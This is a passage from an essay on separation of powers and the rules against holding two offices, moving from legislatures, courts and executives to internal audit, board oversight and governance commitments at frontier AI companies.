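A cooling-off period addresses that weakness by making her wait, say, a year between leaving the legislature and joining the department. The governor then has to promise a job he may no longer control by the time she can take it. But the department goes without a capable head for a year, and James Wilson doubted at Philadelphia that a one-year exclusion would do much against determined intrigue.

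Finally, she could keep both posts and recuse herself, which means stepping aside from any decision where the two conflict. Recusal works best when conflicts are rare and obvious. It works badly if the legislator has to decide herself when she has a conflict, or if conflicts come up so often that she can't do much of her job.

A Nebraska case shows how broadly a strict rule can apply. Gerald Conway had taught business at Wayne State College, a state institution, since 1975, and he joined the state legislature in 1985. He took unpaid leave from the college during regular sessions. The attorney general nevertheless asked the state's supreme court, in *State ex rel. Spire v. Conway*, to remove him from the teaching post. The court could not rule on his legislative seat, because Nebraska's constitution makes the legislature the only judge of its members' qualifications, and it had already decided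 in his favour.

Nebraska's separation clause bars any "person or collection of persons being one of these departments" from exercising the powers of another. The court found two rules in it, one for branches and one for individuals, much as in Virginia's clause of 1776. Conway argued that an assistant professor was not an executive officer, noting that he had no secretary or administrative staff, no part in setting the college's budget and no say over which students he taught. The court replied that the clause does not mention officers or employees, and in 1991 it ruled that he could not keep his teaching job.

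The legislature votes money for the state colleges, so Conway had a personal interest in some of its decisions. But he had no such interest in most bills about roads or crime, and Nebraska paid its legislators only 12,000 dollars a year, so a strict rule keeps out people who cannot afford to give up a public salary. Recusal from votes on the colleges would probably have been enough for someone so junior, though it would not have been enough for the college's president, whose work includes getting money from the legislature. Illinois, whose clause Nebraska seems to have copied, had already moved towards such a distinction. Its supreme court barred a legislator from paid work for the attorney general in 1925, but in 1960 it exempted legislators who performed purely ministerial duties, which leave little room for judgement.

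European human rights law has focused on particular decisions. In Guernsey, an island under the British Crown, an official called the Bailiff presided over both the legislature and the main court. Richard McGonnell wanted permission to live in a converted packing shed, and in 1995 he lost a planning appeal heard by the Bailiff. Five years earlier, as Deputy Bailiff, the same official had presided over the legislature when it adopted the development plan that blocked McGonnell's request.

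In *McGonnell v. United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that the Bailiff's part in the plan's adoption was enough to cast doubt on his impartiality, and that McGonnell had therefore not had a fair hearing. The court did not find that the Bailiff was actually biased. It added that the European Convention on Human Rights does not oblige states to follow any particular theory of the separation of powers. Guernsey could have avoided the violation by finding another judge for this case, without abolishing the Bailiff's double role.

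The ruling had obvious implications for Britain's Lord Chancellor, who was then both a minister and a judge. Lord Irvine, who held the office, announced soon afterwards that he would not sit in cases about legislation he had helped to pass, or in cases that directly engaged the government's interests. This promise of recusal was broad. The government has an interest in a large share of the important cases that reach the highest court, so a judge who has to avoid all of them is of limited use there.

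The 2005 reform made such promises unnecessary by ending the Lord Chancellor's judicial role, but it did not establish the principle of one person, one office. Since 2007 the Lord Chancellor has also been secretary of state for justice, though both posts now belong to the executive.

### A judge who acts as a private individual

Australian law keeps institutions separate but sometimes lets one person serve more than one of them. In the *Boilermakers'* case of 1956, the High Court held that Parliament may not give federal courts work that is neither judicial nor incidental to judicial work. But governments like to use judges for tasks such as approving telephone taps, because the public trusts judges to be impartial. The *persona designata* doctrine (Latin for "designated person") allows Parliament to give such tasks to a judge as an individual, even though it could not give them to the judge's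 court.

A judge might therefore hear a trial in the morning as a member of the court and sign a warrant in the afternoon as a designated person. The judge must consent to the second role, which must be compatible with judging. In *Hilton v. Wells* (1985), the High Court upheld telephone-tap warrants on this basis, three to two. The majority admitted that the doctrine depends on fine distinctions.

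Parliament usually chooses the judge because she is a judge, which is awkward for the doctrine. If her standing makes the warrant more acceptable, she has brought some of the court's reputation to the task, even if the statute says she acts in a private capacity. The dissenting justices in *Hilton* thought the arrangement undermined the separation the *Boilermakers'* case had protected.

Later cases paid more attention to the work itself. In *Grollo v. Palmer* (1995), the High Court said that a task could be incompatible with judicial office if it took up too much of the judge's time, damaged her ability to judge with integrity, or reduced public confidence in her or the courts. The court found that signing warrants was compatible. A year later, in *Wilson*, it found that a federal judge's appointment to advise a minister on Aboriginal heritage near a planned bridge was not. Canada has almost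 abandoned the doctrine. Chief Justice Bora Laskin said in 1978 that courts should treat a power given to a judge as belonging to the judge's official role unless the statute expressly says otherwise.

In the United States, the rule of one person, one office rests mostly on an unwritten tradition. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed federal judges to serve on a commission that wrote sentencing guidelines, and observed that nothing in the constitutional text prohibited such service. The judges' code of conduct was stricter, telling them to refuse government posts concerned with policy outside the law and the administration of justice unless an act of Congress required a judge to serve. Calabresi and Larsen compare the tradition to the old custom that presidents served only two terms, which courts could not enforce but nearly everyone expected presidents to follow.

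All these rules assume that someone can tell when a person is acting as an official. Renan (2020), in *The President's Two Bodies*, shows that this is difficult even when the person has only one office. Tudor lawyers said that the king had a natural body, which could fall ill and die, and a political body, which could not. In Renan's account, American law similarly distinguishes the president, an individual who holds power for a limited time, from the presidency, a continuing institution with staff, procedures and precedents that no single president fully controls.

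This ambiguity causes several familiar disputes. Lawyers disagree about whether a president can pardon himself and whether his social media posts change government policy. Earlier disputes concerned who owned a president's papers. Renan thinks neither idea of the president can settle all these questions. A court that looks only at the institution may ignore a president's prejudiced motives, while a court that looks only at the person may give him immunities that make sense only for the office. Courts have to decide which matters more in each setting and say which constitutional values guided them. An incompatibility rule can keep a person from mixing up two offices, but it does not stop him from treating his one office as his own property.

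### Two posts in one branch

The American legal scholar Elizabeth Magill argued in 2001 that lawyers pay too much attention to the three branches and too little to the individuals and groups who make decisions inside them. A committee chair and a new representative have different powers and motives, though both belong to Congress. So do a cabinet secretary and a career civil servant in the executive branch. Magill would ask how widely the government has spread authority among people in different positions. On this view, giving one person two executive posts, which the Incompatibility Clause does not prohibit, may concentrate power just as much as making a judge a minister.

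The second Trump administration gave some officials two posts at once. In February 2025 the president chose Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, as acting head of the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates complaints from federal whistleblowers. A nurse at a veterans' hospital who wanted to report her department could then find that its secretary also ran the office receiving her report. In May, Marco Rubio became acting national security adviser while remaining secretary of state, a combination Henry Kissinger had also held in the 1970s. The adviser is supposed to help the president weigh the State Department's views against those of other departments, which is harder to do evenly while running the State Department.

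The legal case for these appointments is fairly strong. The Constitution bars executive officers from serving in Congress but not from holding other executive offices. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets a president put someone the Senate has confirmed for one post in temporary charge of many others. Federal law also restricts drawing two salaries more than holding two offices. The main objection is that the Senate judged the person's fitness for a different job. A senator might confirm someone to run veterans' hospitals but not to supervise whistleblower complaints. If the acting appointment lasts long enough, the Senate loses much of its say over the second post. Another objection applies to watchdog offices, which Congress created to be independent of the departments they investigate.

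Stephen Miran's case was harder, because the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is meant to set interest rates without instructions from the White House. Miran chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers when the Senate confirmed him to the Federal Reserve's board in September 2025. He took unpaid leave from the White House instead of resigning. The law requires board members to devote their entire time to the board's business, and his defenders could say that he was doing so while on leave.

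Conway had also taken unpaid leave, and such leave has the same limitation in both cases. It stops officials from doing two jobs in the same hours, but they still have a reason to please the employer they expect to go back to. Miran resigned from the White House post in February 2026. But a governor who hopes for another term at the Federal Reserve still needs the president's nomination, so even a complete break between the two offices leaves some of the temptation that worried Luther Martin.

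## The case for undivided authority

Rules against holding two offices are meant to prevent concentrated authority. Other writers have worried more about governments that cannot act, or that fail without anyone being clearly at fault. Some wanted a single person to head a separate executive, some wanted to join the executive to the legislature, and some wanted one assembly to hold every power of the state.

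### One person to act and to blame

In *The Federalist 70*, published in March 1788, Hamilton answered people who thought a vigorous executive had no place in a republic. He wrote that one man will generally act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a group, and that each extra person makes the group slower. He also argued that people often oppose a plan because they had no part in it or because someone they dislike drew it up. If they were consulted and disapproved, their pride makes them want the plan to fail.

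Hamilton did not apply this argument for undivided authority to legislatures, where he thought a quick decision was "oftener an evil than a benefit". He argued that party quarrels in a legislature encourage deliberation and restrain the majority, and that they have to stop once a law passes, whereas colleagues in a divided executive can obstruct a measure at every stage. He therefore defended separate branches and objected only to dividing authority within the executive.

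Hamilton gave more weight to the difficulty of assigning blame when authority is divided. A constitution can divide the executive between equals, like the two consuls of ancient Rome, or it can make one man obtain the consent of a council. In both cases an official who has done badly can claim that he was overruled, and few citizens will take the trouble to find out whether it is true. New York's governor shared only one power with a council, that of appointing officials. When scandalous appointments followed, the governor blamed the council and the council blamed his nominations. Hamilton also denied that a council makes abuse less likely. He argued that six or twelve people can easily conspire and have more influence together than any one of them, while the public watches a lone executive more closely.

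The evidence for this is thin. Hamilton admitted that history taught little on the subject, and he declined to name the bad appointments, to spare the people involved. He also listed secrecy as an advantage, but the public cannot blame an executive for something it never hears about. And a single executive still has subordinates to blame. But his point that shared decisions obscure responsibility is hard to dismiss, and it will be familiar to anyone who has tried to find out which member of a committee was responsible for a bad decision.

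### A cabinet inside parliament

The English journalist Walter Bagehot opposed a different division, the one between legislature and executive. In *The English Constitution*, written in the 1860s, he argued that England's system worked because of the "nearly complete fusion" of the two, while other books of the time praised England for keeping them apart. The cabinet was a committee that Parliament in effect chose to run the country, and it could dissolve the House of Commons that had chosen it.

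Bagehot's best example is taxation. An American treasury secretary who wants a tax has to persuade the chairman of a congressional committee, who has to persuade the committee, which has to persuade the House. If the tax then raises too little money, each of them can say that someone else changed the plan. "Whom, then, can you punish," Bagehot asked. He thought Congress suffers too, because it makes decisions whose effects fall on other people. In England the ministers who need the money also lead the majority that votes for it.

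Bagehot also thought a fused government could change leaders faster. During the Crimean War, Parliament replaced Lord Aberdeen's able but peaceable cabinet with one under a more warlike prime minister. Americans would have had to wait for the end of a fixed term. Bagehot argued that the leader who suits quiet times is often the wrong one for a crisis, so a country needs a way to replace "the pilot of the calm by the pilot of the storm". He found undivided authority tolerable partly because Parliament could take it away at any time.

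Hamilton would have objected that the cabinet is itself a council. Bagehot reported that its meetings were completely secret and that nobody normally kept official minutes. Voters could punish the whole cabinet for a failed tax, but they could not find out which minister had argued for it. Fusion makes the governing party easier to blame, though it may do little to identify the person at fault.

### Letting legislators into the cabinet

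Lloyd Cutler wanted to bring some of this fusion to the United States by repealing the rule that keeps members of Congress out of executive office. He led the Committee on the Constitutional System, a reform group, with Senator Nancy Kassebaum and former treasury secretary Douglas Dillon. In May 1982, Dillon complained that the American system could not "clearly place the responsibility for action in any one place", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Move afoot to modify US 'divided powers' system*.

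Cutler argued, as Calabresi and Larsen report, that voters choose a president for his programme and Congress then rejects it or rewrites it beyond recognition. He contrasted this with Margaret Thatcher, who won a modest majority in 1979 and could count on passing everything she proposed. One amendment he proposed would have allowed or required a president to fill half the cabinet with members of Congress from his own party. They would keep their seats, and Cutler hoped they would bring their colleagues' support and feel jointly responsible for the results. Justice Joseph Story had made a related complaint in the 1830s. He thought that because ministers could not defend their measures in Congress, the president had to work through legislators who might not understand those measures, and so escaped public responsibility.

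Calabresi and Larsen first question whether the deadlock exists. The political scientist David Mayhew counted 267 major statutes enacted between 1947 and 1990, and found that Congress passed them at about the same rate whether or not one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. This is good evidence against the idea that party division paralyses the government, though Mayhew conceded that his count rested on many disputable judgements. It is weaker evidence against Cutler, because the ban on joint office was in force for the whole period and a count of laws passed leaves out the laws that the country needed and did not get.

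Their second, better reply is that a president who needed his ministers' votes in Congress could not control them, and would end up "imprisoned by his Cabinet". British prime ministers are strong for reasons that Cutler's amendment would not reproduce, such as their influence over when elections happen and who may stand for the party. Even they have trouble with colleagues. Winston Churchill reportedly told Franklin Roosevelt that he never worried about Parliament but constantly had to keep his cabinet's support. Bagehot, who disliked the American system, agreed. He wrote that ministers who sat in Congress would "eclipse the President himself", so the founders were wise, given their own aims, to keep them out.

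In practice this defeats the modest version of the reform. Others in Cutler's group wanted much more. Donald Robinson, for example, would have merged the House and the Senate and allowed early elections when the branches deadlocked. Calabresi and Larsen answer that Americans lack the disciplined parties on which British government depends. That may be true, but it is an objection to bringing Bagehot's system to America and doesn't weaken his argument for the system itself.

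### Specialised bodies under one authority

The British fusion of powers still lets Parliament and the cabinet threaten each other. Marxist-Leninist states reject even this mutual check. Under their doctrine of unified power, a single assembly holds all state authority and delegates tasks to other bodies. Karl Marx admired the Paris Commune of 1871 because its council both made the laws and carried them out. Yuri Steklov, who helped draft Soviet Russia's constitution of 1918, said that bourgeois constitutions artificially separated legislative, executive and judicial powers, and that the Soviet constitution would concentrate them in the Congress of Soviets.

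The doctrine allows the assembly to leave some work to other bodies. The Soviet constitution of 1936 reserved legislation for the Supreme Soviet and gave administrators, courts and prosecutors their own duties. Andrey Vyshinsky, a Soviet procurator general, insisted that this was a division of labour, not a separation of powers. A complex economy needed specialists, but their authority still came from the Supreme Soviet. China has a similar arrangement. The government, courts and prosecutors must report to the National People's Congress and its standing committee, which supervise them, and the congress can choose and remove their leaders. Wu Bangguo, then chairman of the standing committee, said in 2008 that the congress must not do these bodies' work for them.

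China's system is the clearest case of specialised functions without independent institutions. A Chinese court can have trained judges, its own procedures and a task that no other body performs, but the congress can replace the court's leaders if it is displeased with them, and the court has no comparable power over the congress. The advantages of this arrangement are that experts do expert work, someone can settle disputes between departments, and no department can block overall policy. Peng Zhen, a senior Chinese Communist, argued that it also avoids excessive centralisation.

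Nobody inside the state can overrule the congress, and the public has no reliable way to do so from outside because the ruling party controls the elections. A defender can say that the congress represents the people, so a court able to resist it would be resisting them, but this argument depends on voters being able to remove the congress.

### Whether politics is restraint enough

The argument that outside pressure can restrain undivided authority is much stronger in democracies. The American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule wrote in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that Congress and the courts defer to the executive in emergencies because of its advantage in "speed, secrecy and decisiveness". Their later book, *The Executive Unbound*, argues that politics and public opinion now restrain presidents better than the separation of powers does. On this view, a president may be able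 to ignore a congressional committee but cannot do much for long without the public's trust.

Madison also relied mainly on the people to control the government, but did not think that was enough. One reason to agree with him is that the public needs information to judge the executive, and an executive that acts fast and in secret will not volunteer damaging information. Mayhew, whom Calabresi and Larsen cite for another purpose, found that Congress held highly publicised investigations of the executive about as often when the president's own party controlled it as when the other party did. Congresses run by Harry Truman's fellow Democrats carried out some of the most politically damaging investigations of the period. In such cases a separate institution supplied much of the information the public used to judge the president, so it is hard to see the two kinds of restraint as rivals.

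A vote is also a clumsy way to control someone who is responsible for everything. A citizen who approves of the president's economic policy but opposes his war has only one vote to express both opinions.

### Several executives, each with one field

Berry and Gersen (2008), in *The Unbundled Executive*, start from that problem and use Hamilton's argument about blame to argue against his conclusion. They propose that voters elect several executives, each with exclusive charge of a subject such as war, education or the environment.

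Suppose a governor runs the schools, the roads and the water supply. Most voters want clean water, but a chemical company offers to pay for her next campaign if she lets it pollute a river. She can accept and still win if she does well enough on schools and roads. A separately elected water commissioner could not make this trade, because she would have nothing else to offer the voters. Separate elections also let voters choose people for different abilities, since the best military leader may not be the best manager of schools.

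Berry and Gersen say that Hamilton confused the number of executives with the overlap between them. On their account, he was right about councils, because several people there share one decision. But if the water is dirty and only one person is in charge of water, it is clear whom to blame. Dividing duties this way also preserves speed. War may need a single commander, but that commander need not also run the schools. Hamilton himself had noticed a similar division in Rome, where the consuls came to draw lots, one governing the city while the other commanded in the provinces. He thought that this had prevented many quarrels.

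American states already divide executive authority to some extent among separately elected officials. In 2002, voters elected the attorney general in 43 states and the treasurer in 38, and the average state had 6.7 elected executive offices. Only Maine, New Hampshire and New Jersey elected a governor and no other executive official. Berry and Gersen report from their own statistical work that some division of this kind brings policy closer to what the public wants, while too much takes it further away. They also cite the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, who found that elected utility regulators adopt more consumer-friendly policies than appointed ones, though voters may want electricity bills so low that power stations suffer.

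The proposal has drawbacks, most of which Berry and Gersen admit. Voters have to keep track of more officials, and two dozen elected offices on a local ballot is not unusual. Related policies may also clash. Berry and Gersen concede that a single executive would probably coordinate them better, though a chief who relies on biased reports from subordinates may also coordinate badly. Their answer to the objection about energy, that the states plainly function, is less convincing because no governor has to conduct a foreign war. They also say little about who decides where one field ends and another begins. A dam that generates power, floods a nature reserve and protects a naval base could belong to three executives, and requiring all three to agree would recreate the kind of executive council Hamilton opposed.

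### A chief executive who answers for the result

The same case can be made for a frontier AI company. If attackers start using a newly released model to break into hospital computer systems, a chief executive with full authority can withdraw it that night, while five independent department heads may spend the night arguing. A board that had given the whole job to one person would also know whom to dismiss afterwards. When the job is divided, the head of policy can say that the limit was clear, the testers can say that they recorded the hints, the reviewer can say that the policy never mentioned hints, and the head of release can say that the reviewer approved.

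This depends on somebody being able and willing to dismiss her. Hamilton's executive faced voters who lived with the results of his decisions. A chief executive answers to a board and shareholders, who may profit from an early launch, while the hospital's patients have no vote. A board that can replace its chief executive in a crisis has roughly the power that Bagehot admired in Parliament, but a founder who controls most of the shareholder votes can take that power away. The company can then still act quickly, and everyone knows whom to blame, but nobody can remove that person.

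The company could instead follow Berry and Gersen's proposal and put one executive in sole charge of hacking risks and another in sole charge of biological risks. It would be easy to hold each responsible for her own tests. But releasing a model is a single act that affects both fields, so either one person would still have to make the final decision or the two executives would have to agree. If the chief executive appoints both and can dismiss them, most of the benefit disappears, because in the original proposal it came from separate elections. An executive who sets the limit for hacking, runs the test and judges the result also has the same freedom the chief executive had, but over a smaller area.

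The dispute about speed is the easiest to settle, because some decisions need to be made faster than others. Hamilton wanted quick execution and slow lawmaking, and a company can have both. It could let the head of incidents withdraw a dangerous model at any hour without approval, but require the board's consent to raise the limit from 5 break-ins to 8.

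## Applying the principle inside a private AI company

Dividing a company's authority among its departments and board treats the company as a small state, but the comparison is imperfect. A company has owners and exists to make money, people can leave it, and it operates under courts and regulators it does not control. Some of these differences weaken the case for separating powers inside a company, and others strengthen it.

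### How a company differs from a state

Nobody owns a state, so a president who gathers all its powers takes what belongs to the citizens, while a founder who directs every department of her own company takes nothing from anyone. Shareholders are entitled to a single strong leader if they want one. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. An independent trust may appoint most of the directors, and investors who dislike this arrangement need not buy the shares.

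But this argument covers only people who agreed to the arrangement, and the patients of a hacked hospital never did. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so even careful owners have reason to accept risks that the patients would refuse.

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues that a company's commercial purpose strengthens the case for separation, even though a team that delays a product costs money and earns none. He reasons that a government's executive branch serves the public, and disputes about its powers concern how it can do so best. In an AI company, the people working for the general good and the people working for profit have different aims, so the first group needs more protection. This argument is strongest for companies that have publicly promised to put humanity first.

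Customers and employees can leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a country, and this usually restrains a badly run company. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, it weakened restraint instead. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees threatened to resign in large numbers and investors pressed for his return. He was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him then left. Caputo adds that almost half of the company's AI safety researchers had left by October 2024. Resignation may be an honourable protest, but it leaves fewer people inside the company to object next time.

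Companies also answer to outside authorities. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general said that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a lawsuit usually follows the harm, and regulators may lack the companies' technical knowledge, so outside control may not work well enough to replace separation inside a company. One reason to separate functions internally is therefore to give outsiders information they can trust.

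Some of the constitutional arguments apply to companies better than others. Waldron was mainly concerned with people whom the government accuses and punishes, so his argument applies less well to a decision to release a model, which rarely singles anyone out. Madison's argument applies better because it requires only ambitious people and others with the means and motive to resist them, and companies have both.

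Locke expected legislators who live under their own laws to keep those laws bearable. A safety framework mainly restrains the company that writes it, so the same incentive becomes a danger, because the company may make the framework too lenient.

### An agency that investigates, prosecutes and judges

The closest public model for such a company is an agency that combines several powers. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, makes rules for American businesses, investigates and prosecutes suspected violations, and decides whether a business broke the law. Congress accepted this combination, but in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 it required such agencies to keep the roles of some officials separate. The provision, now 5 U.S.C. 554(d), applies when a statute requires an agency to decide a case on the record after a hearing.

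Suppose the commission's lawyers suspect a company of false advertising. They investigate, and the commissioners vote to issue a complaint. The lawyers then present the case to an administrative law judge, an agency official who hears the evidence and writes the first decision. She may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and a chance to take part. She also may not work under anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency. The lawyers who worked on the case may not advise on the decision in that case or a factually related one, except as witnesses or counsel in public proceedings.

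The restriction on the lawyers depends on which cases they have worked on. A lawyer who investigated this advertiser could still advise on the decision in an unrelated case. A small agency can therefore keep people with scarce expertise, as long as it records what each person did in each case.

The commissioners are exempt from the rule. They vote to bring the complaint and also decide any appeal by the losing side. So the statute separates functions, and it separates individuals below the top, but it keeps the functions within one institution. A company that copied it could bar a tester from privately advising the person who reviews her results and still have the chief executive supervise both.

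Another exemption covers applications for initial licences. The usual explanation is that such decisions depend more on policy and technical facts than on blame, so the decision-maker may need to talk freely to the agency's experts. Deciding whether to release a new model looks much like deciding one of these applications. But it would be a mistake for a company to copy the American exemption by separating people strictly when it investigates an accident and letting them mix when it approves a release. An ordinary applicant for a licence is an outsider whom the agency has no reason to favour, whereas in the company the applicant and the licensing authority have the same employer.

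The Constitution requires less than the statute does. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board held a hearing to investigate a doctor who performed abortions. His lawyer could attend but could not cross-examine witnesses. The same board then planned a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence. A lower federal court stopped the board, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

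The Court presumed that the board's members were honest and could keep an open mind. It pointed out that a judge who finds probable cause and issues an arrest warrant may later preside at the trial, where the question is different. Someone who objects to the same body investigating and judging must show that the particular circumstances create too great a risk of bias. The Court also left legislatures free to require more separation than the Constitution does.

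*Withrow* is a weak precedent for companies that want to combine these jobs. The doctor feared that people who had investigated him would be too ready to find him guilty, whereas people who have worked on a model for a year may be too ready to find it safe. The doctor could also challenge the board in court, but outsiders may never learn that a company's review took place.

### Dividing an executive against itself

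The American constitutional lawyer Neal Katyal proposed going further in *Internal Separation of Powers*, a 2006 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. He thought Congress had largely given up restraining the president, and that the next best protection was to divide the executive branch internally. He recommended separate departments with overlapping responsibilities, mandatory review of one agency's actions by another, and protection for career civil servants. He also wanted agencies to report to Congress, and an impartial official to settle disputes between agencies.

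His starting point fits AI companies fairly well, because outside control over them is often slow or weak. But he favors overlap, which conflicts with giving each department its own task. Two teams that test the same model for the same danger repeat each other's work, but if their results differ, the company learns that at least one of its methods has a problem, which a single team might never have discovered.

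Katyal's scheme leaves the president above the rival departments and free to side with whichever he prefers. Their rivalry can ensure that he hears objections, and perhaps that a record of them survives.

Caputo borrows ideas from agencies that are partly outside the president's control, such as the Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president may dismiss them only for cause. It funds itself with interest on government securities, so it doesn't depend on Congress for a budget. Without these protections, a president might use it to stimulate the economy before every election.

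In Caputo's view, OpenAI's structure in 2024 was promising but lacked these protections. A Preparedness Team measured dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which could recommend precautions. The company's leadership made the decision, and the board could overrule it. But the chief executive chose the group's members after consulting the board, and the membership changed every year. If the team reported a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore had to oversee the chief executive using information from people he had appointed.

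Caputo would have the board ratify the appointments, protect the members from dismissal, and set aside money, independent of the company's growth, for their work. He admits that safety teams with such protection would slow the company down. He thinks external regulation would still be necessary, and concedes that the 2023 boardroom fight shows institutions alone may not be enough. His reform would turn the safety staff into something like a separate institution inside the company, but their protection would depend on the board's own security.

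### The three lines model

Companies also have their own method of dividing the work of control, called the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, popularised it in 2013 and revised it in 2020, and banks use it widely. In the original version, the first line is the staff who run the business and create its risks. The second line is specialists in risk and compliance, who set standards and monitor whether the business meets them. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether the controls work and reports to the board as well as to management.

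Suppose an AI company restricts which staff can access an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Engineers open and close the access accounts. A risk team decides which jobs qualify for access, reads a monthly summary, and questions the engineers if the number of accounts grows.

Later, an internal auditor picks 50 accounts from the complete list and finds that 6 belong to people who changed jobs months ago. She asks the engineers why the accounts are still open and the risk team why its monthly review missed them. She may discover that the summary gave only the total. She reports both failures to a committee of the board. Management agrees to fix the problem by a certain date, and the auditor checks afterwards that it has. She does not redesign the system herself, because she would then have to audit her own work.

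Internal audit is a separate institution within the company, with its own head, plan of work and route to the board. Professional standards also separate individuals, since an auditor who ran an operation within the past year should not audit it. The division between engineers and the risk team is looser. It separates two functions, but the 2020 revision allows a company to blend them, so one manager could be responsible for both.

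The three lines model has a poor record in banking. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), a British parliamentary commission on the industry after the financial crisis concluded that the three lines had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Banks had blurred the responsibilities, and risk and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue. An AI company that copies only the organisation chart could easily repeat these failures, especially if its researchers have far more prestige than its auditors.

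### Internal audit for frontier AI

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). A year later, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, he argued that they should set up the third line, internal audit. The auditors would assess the company's risk management, controls and governance. They would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett also suggested that whistleblowers could bring their concerns to the auditors.

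He expected the greatest benefit to come from a better-informed board. For example, if the auditors find that a safety test would miss the ability it is meant to detect, the directors no longer have to rely on the test's author to tell them. But audits take up staff time, and senior managers may win the auditors over to their own view. In a new field, auditors may also fail to recognise a bad practice and so not report it.

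*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the mandate into audits of a model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance. A model audit might check whether a test for biological weapons knowledge reflects what the model can really do. Model audits provide the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and may delay a release, and their findings become outdated quickly as people discover new ways to get around safeguards. A system audit might check access to the weights or the monitoring of users. A governance audit might examine who can override a decision to delay a release. Governance changes more slowly, so these audits cost less and stay useful for longer.

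This gives companies a reason to favour governance audits, which also cause the least inconvenience. But perfect minutes of a release meeting are of little use if the committee was given wrong test results. Gomez and colleagues think combining all three kinds of audit gives the most durable assurance, though at the highest total cost.

The company must also choose between internal and outside auditors. Internal auditors know the organisation and pose less of a security risk, but they depend on it for their careers. An outside firm looks more independent, but giving it technical secrets increases the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company can call on outside specialists. The executive could limit each specialist's access, so that someone who needs one set of test results does not also see the whole codebase.

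Auditors could begin with policies and organisation charts, then read internal reports and interview staff. To verify a technical claim, they may need the logs, the code or the model itself. Gomez and colleagues describe ways to limit the security risk, such as access that expires, or a closed environment from which auditors cannot copy files. A company could abuse such limits by calling every awkward document too sensitive to share. Making management justify each refusal to the board would be a sensible precaution.

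Audits are harder to time in AI than in most industries. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases in a row. Continuous checking avoids this but takes more of the development and safety teams' time. A company could audit its governance once a year and check the tests before every major release.

Gomez and colleagues base their comparison on auditing standards and published research, not on trials in AI companies. They found little evidence that anyone yet gave these companies assurance about their overall governance or whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

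### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page commitment to four layers of "controls and audits". The design resembles the three lines model, with an outside auditor added.

The companies first promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. The controls cover training and deployment, and areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack into other systems. This layer identifies monitoring as a function but does not require a separate institution or separate people to perform it, so the engineers who train a model could also monitor it.

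The next layer is an internal team. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' promise to "empower" this team to ensure that the controls work and "that any issues are remediated". This separates the function of checking the controls from that of operating them. The separation is also institutional only if the team has its own authority, and it extends to individuals only if nobody on the team also built the controls. The quoted text requires neither condition. Making the team responsible for ensuring that issues are fixed adds a difficulty, because people who help with repairs may later have to check them.

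The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator. This is the Accord's clearest separation of institutions, because the auditor works for another organisation. This layer normally separates individuals too, but the Accord does not prevent a former employee from auditing controls she designed last year.

The last layer is an independent committee of the board, which oversees the controls and receives reports from everyone who operates or audits them. The committee is part of the company, not an outside institution. If "independent" means that no executive may be a member, the committee separates the people who manage from the people who oversee, as well as the two functions.

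The committee also has to ensure that the company fixes any problems, but the Accord does not prescribe what it must do about a serious one. A company could therefore complete all four layers and still release a model while the committee was waiting for an answer, which makes this mostly a negative check in Vile's terms.

### Europe's incompatibility rule

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific about who does what. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its eighth commitment divides the management of systemic risks, such as large-scale harm from the most capable models, into four responsibilities.

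The executives who run research or product development are also responsible for the risks their work creates. A head of research, for instance, cannot leave the dangers of her model entirely to a safety department. This arrangement deliberately combines two functions so that the people best able to reduce a risk remain answerable for it.

Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and must not also lead the research or product development that may create the risk. This incompatibility rule, like those for legislators and ministers, separates individuals as well as functions, though both executives may still answer to the same chief executive.

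A committee of the board or another suitable independent body is responsible for oversight. Someone such as the head of internal audit is responsible for assurance, supported by an audit department or its equivalent and by outside help where appropriate. This separates institutions inside the company and gives the board information from people who do not manage the risk. Gomez and colleagues point out that companies keep discretion over how to organise the assurance.

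The Code presents this allocation as a way to satisfy the commitment and lets companies adapt it to their size and structure, so a company that departs from it hasn't necessarily broken the commitment. But a company whose head of research also monitors research risks would have to explain why, which it could avoid doing under the Accord.

### What makes an auditor independent

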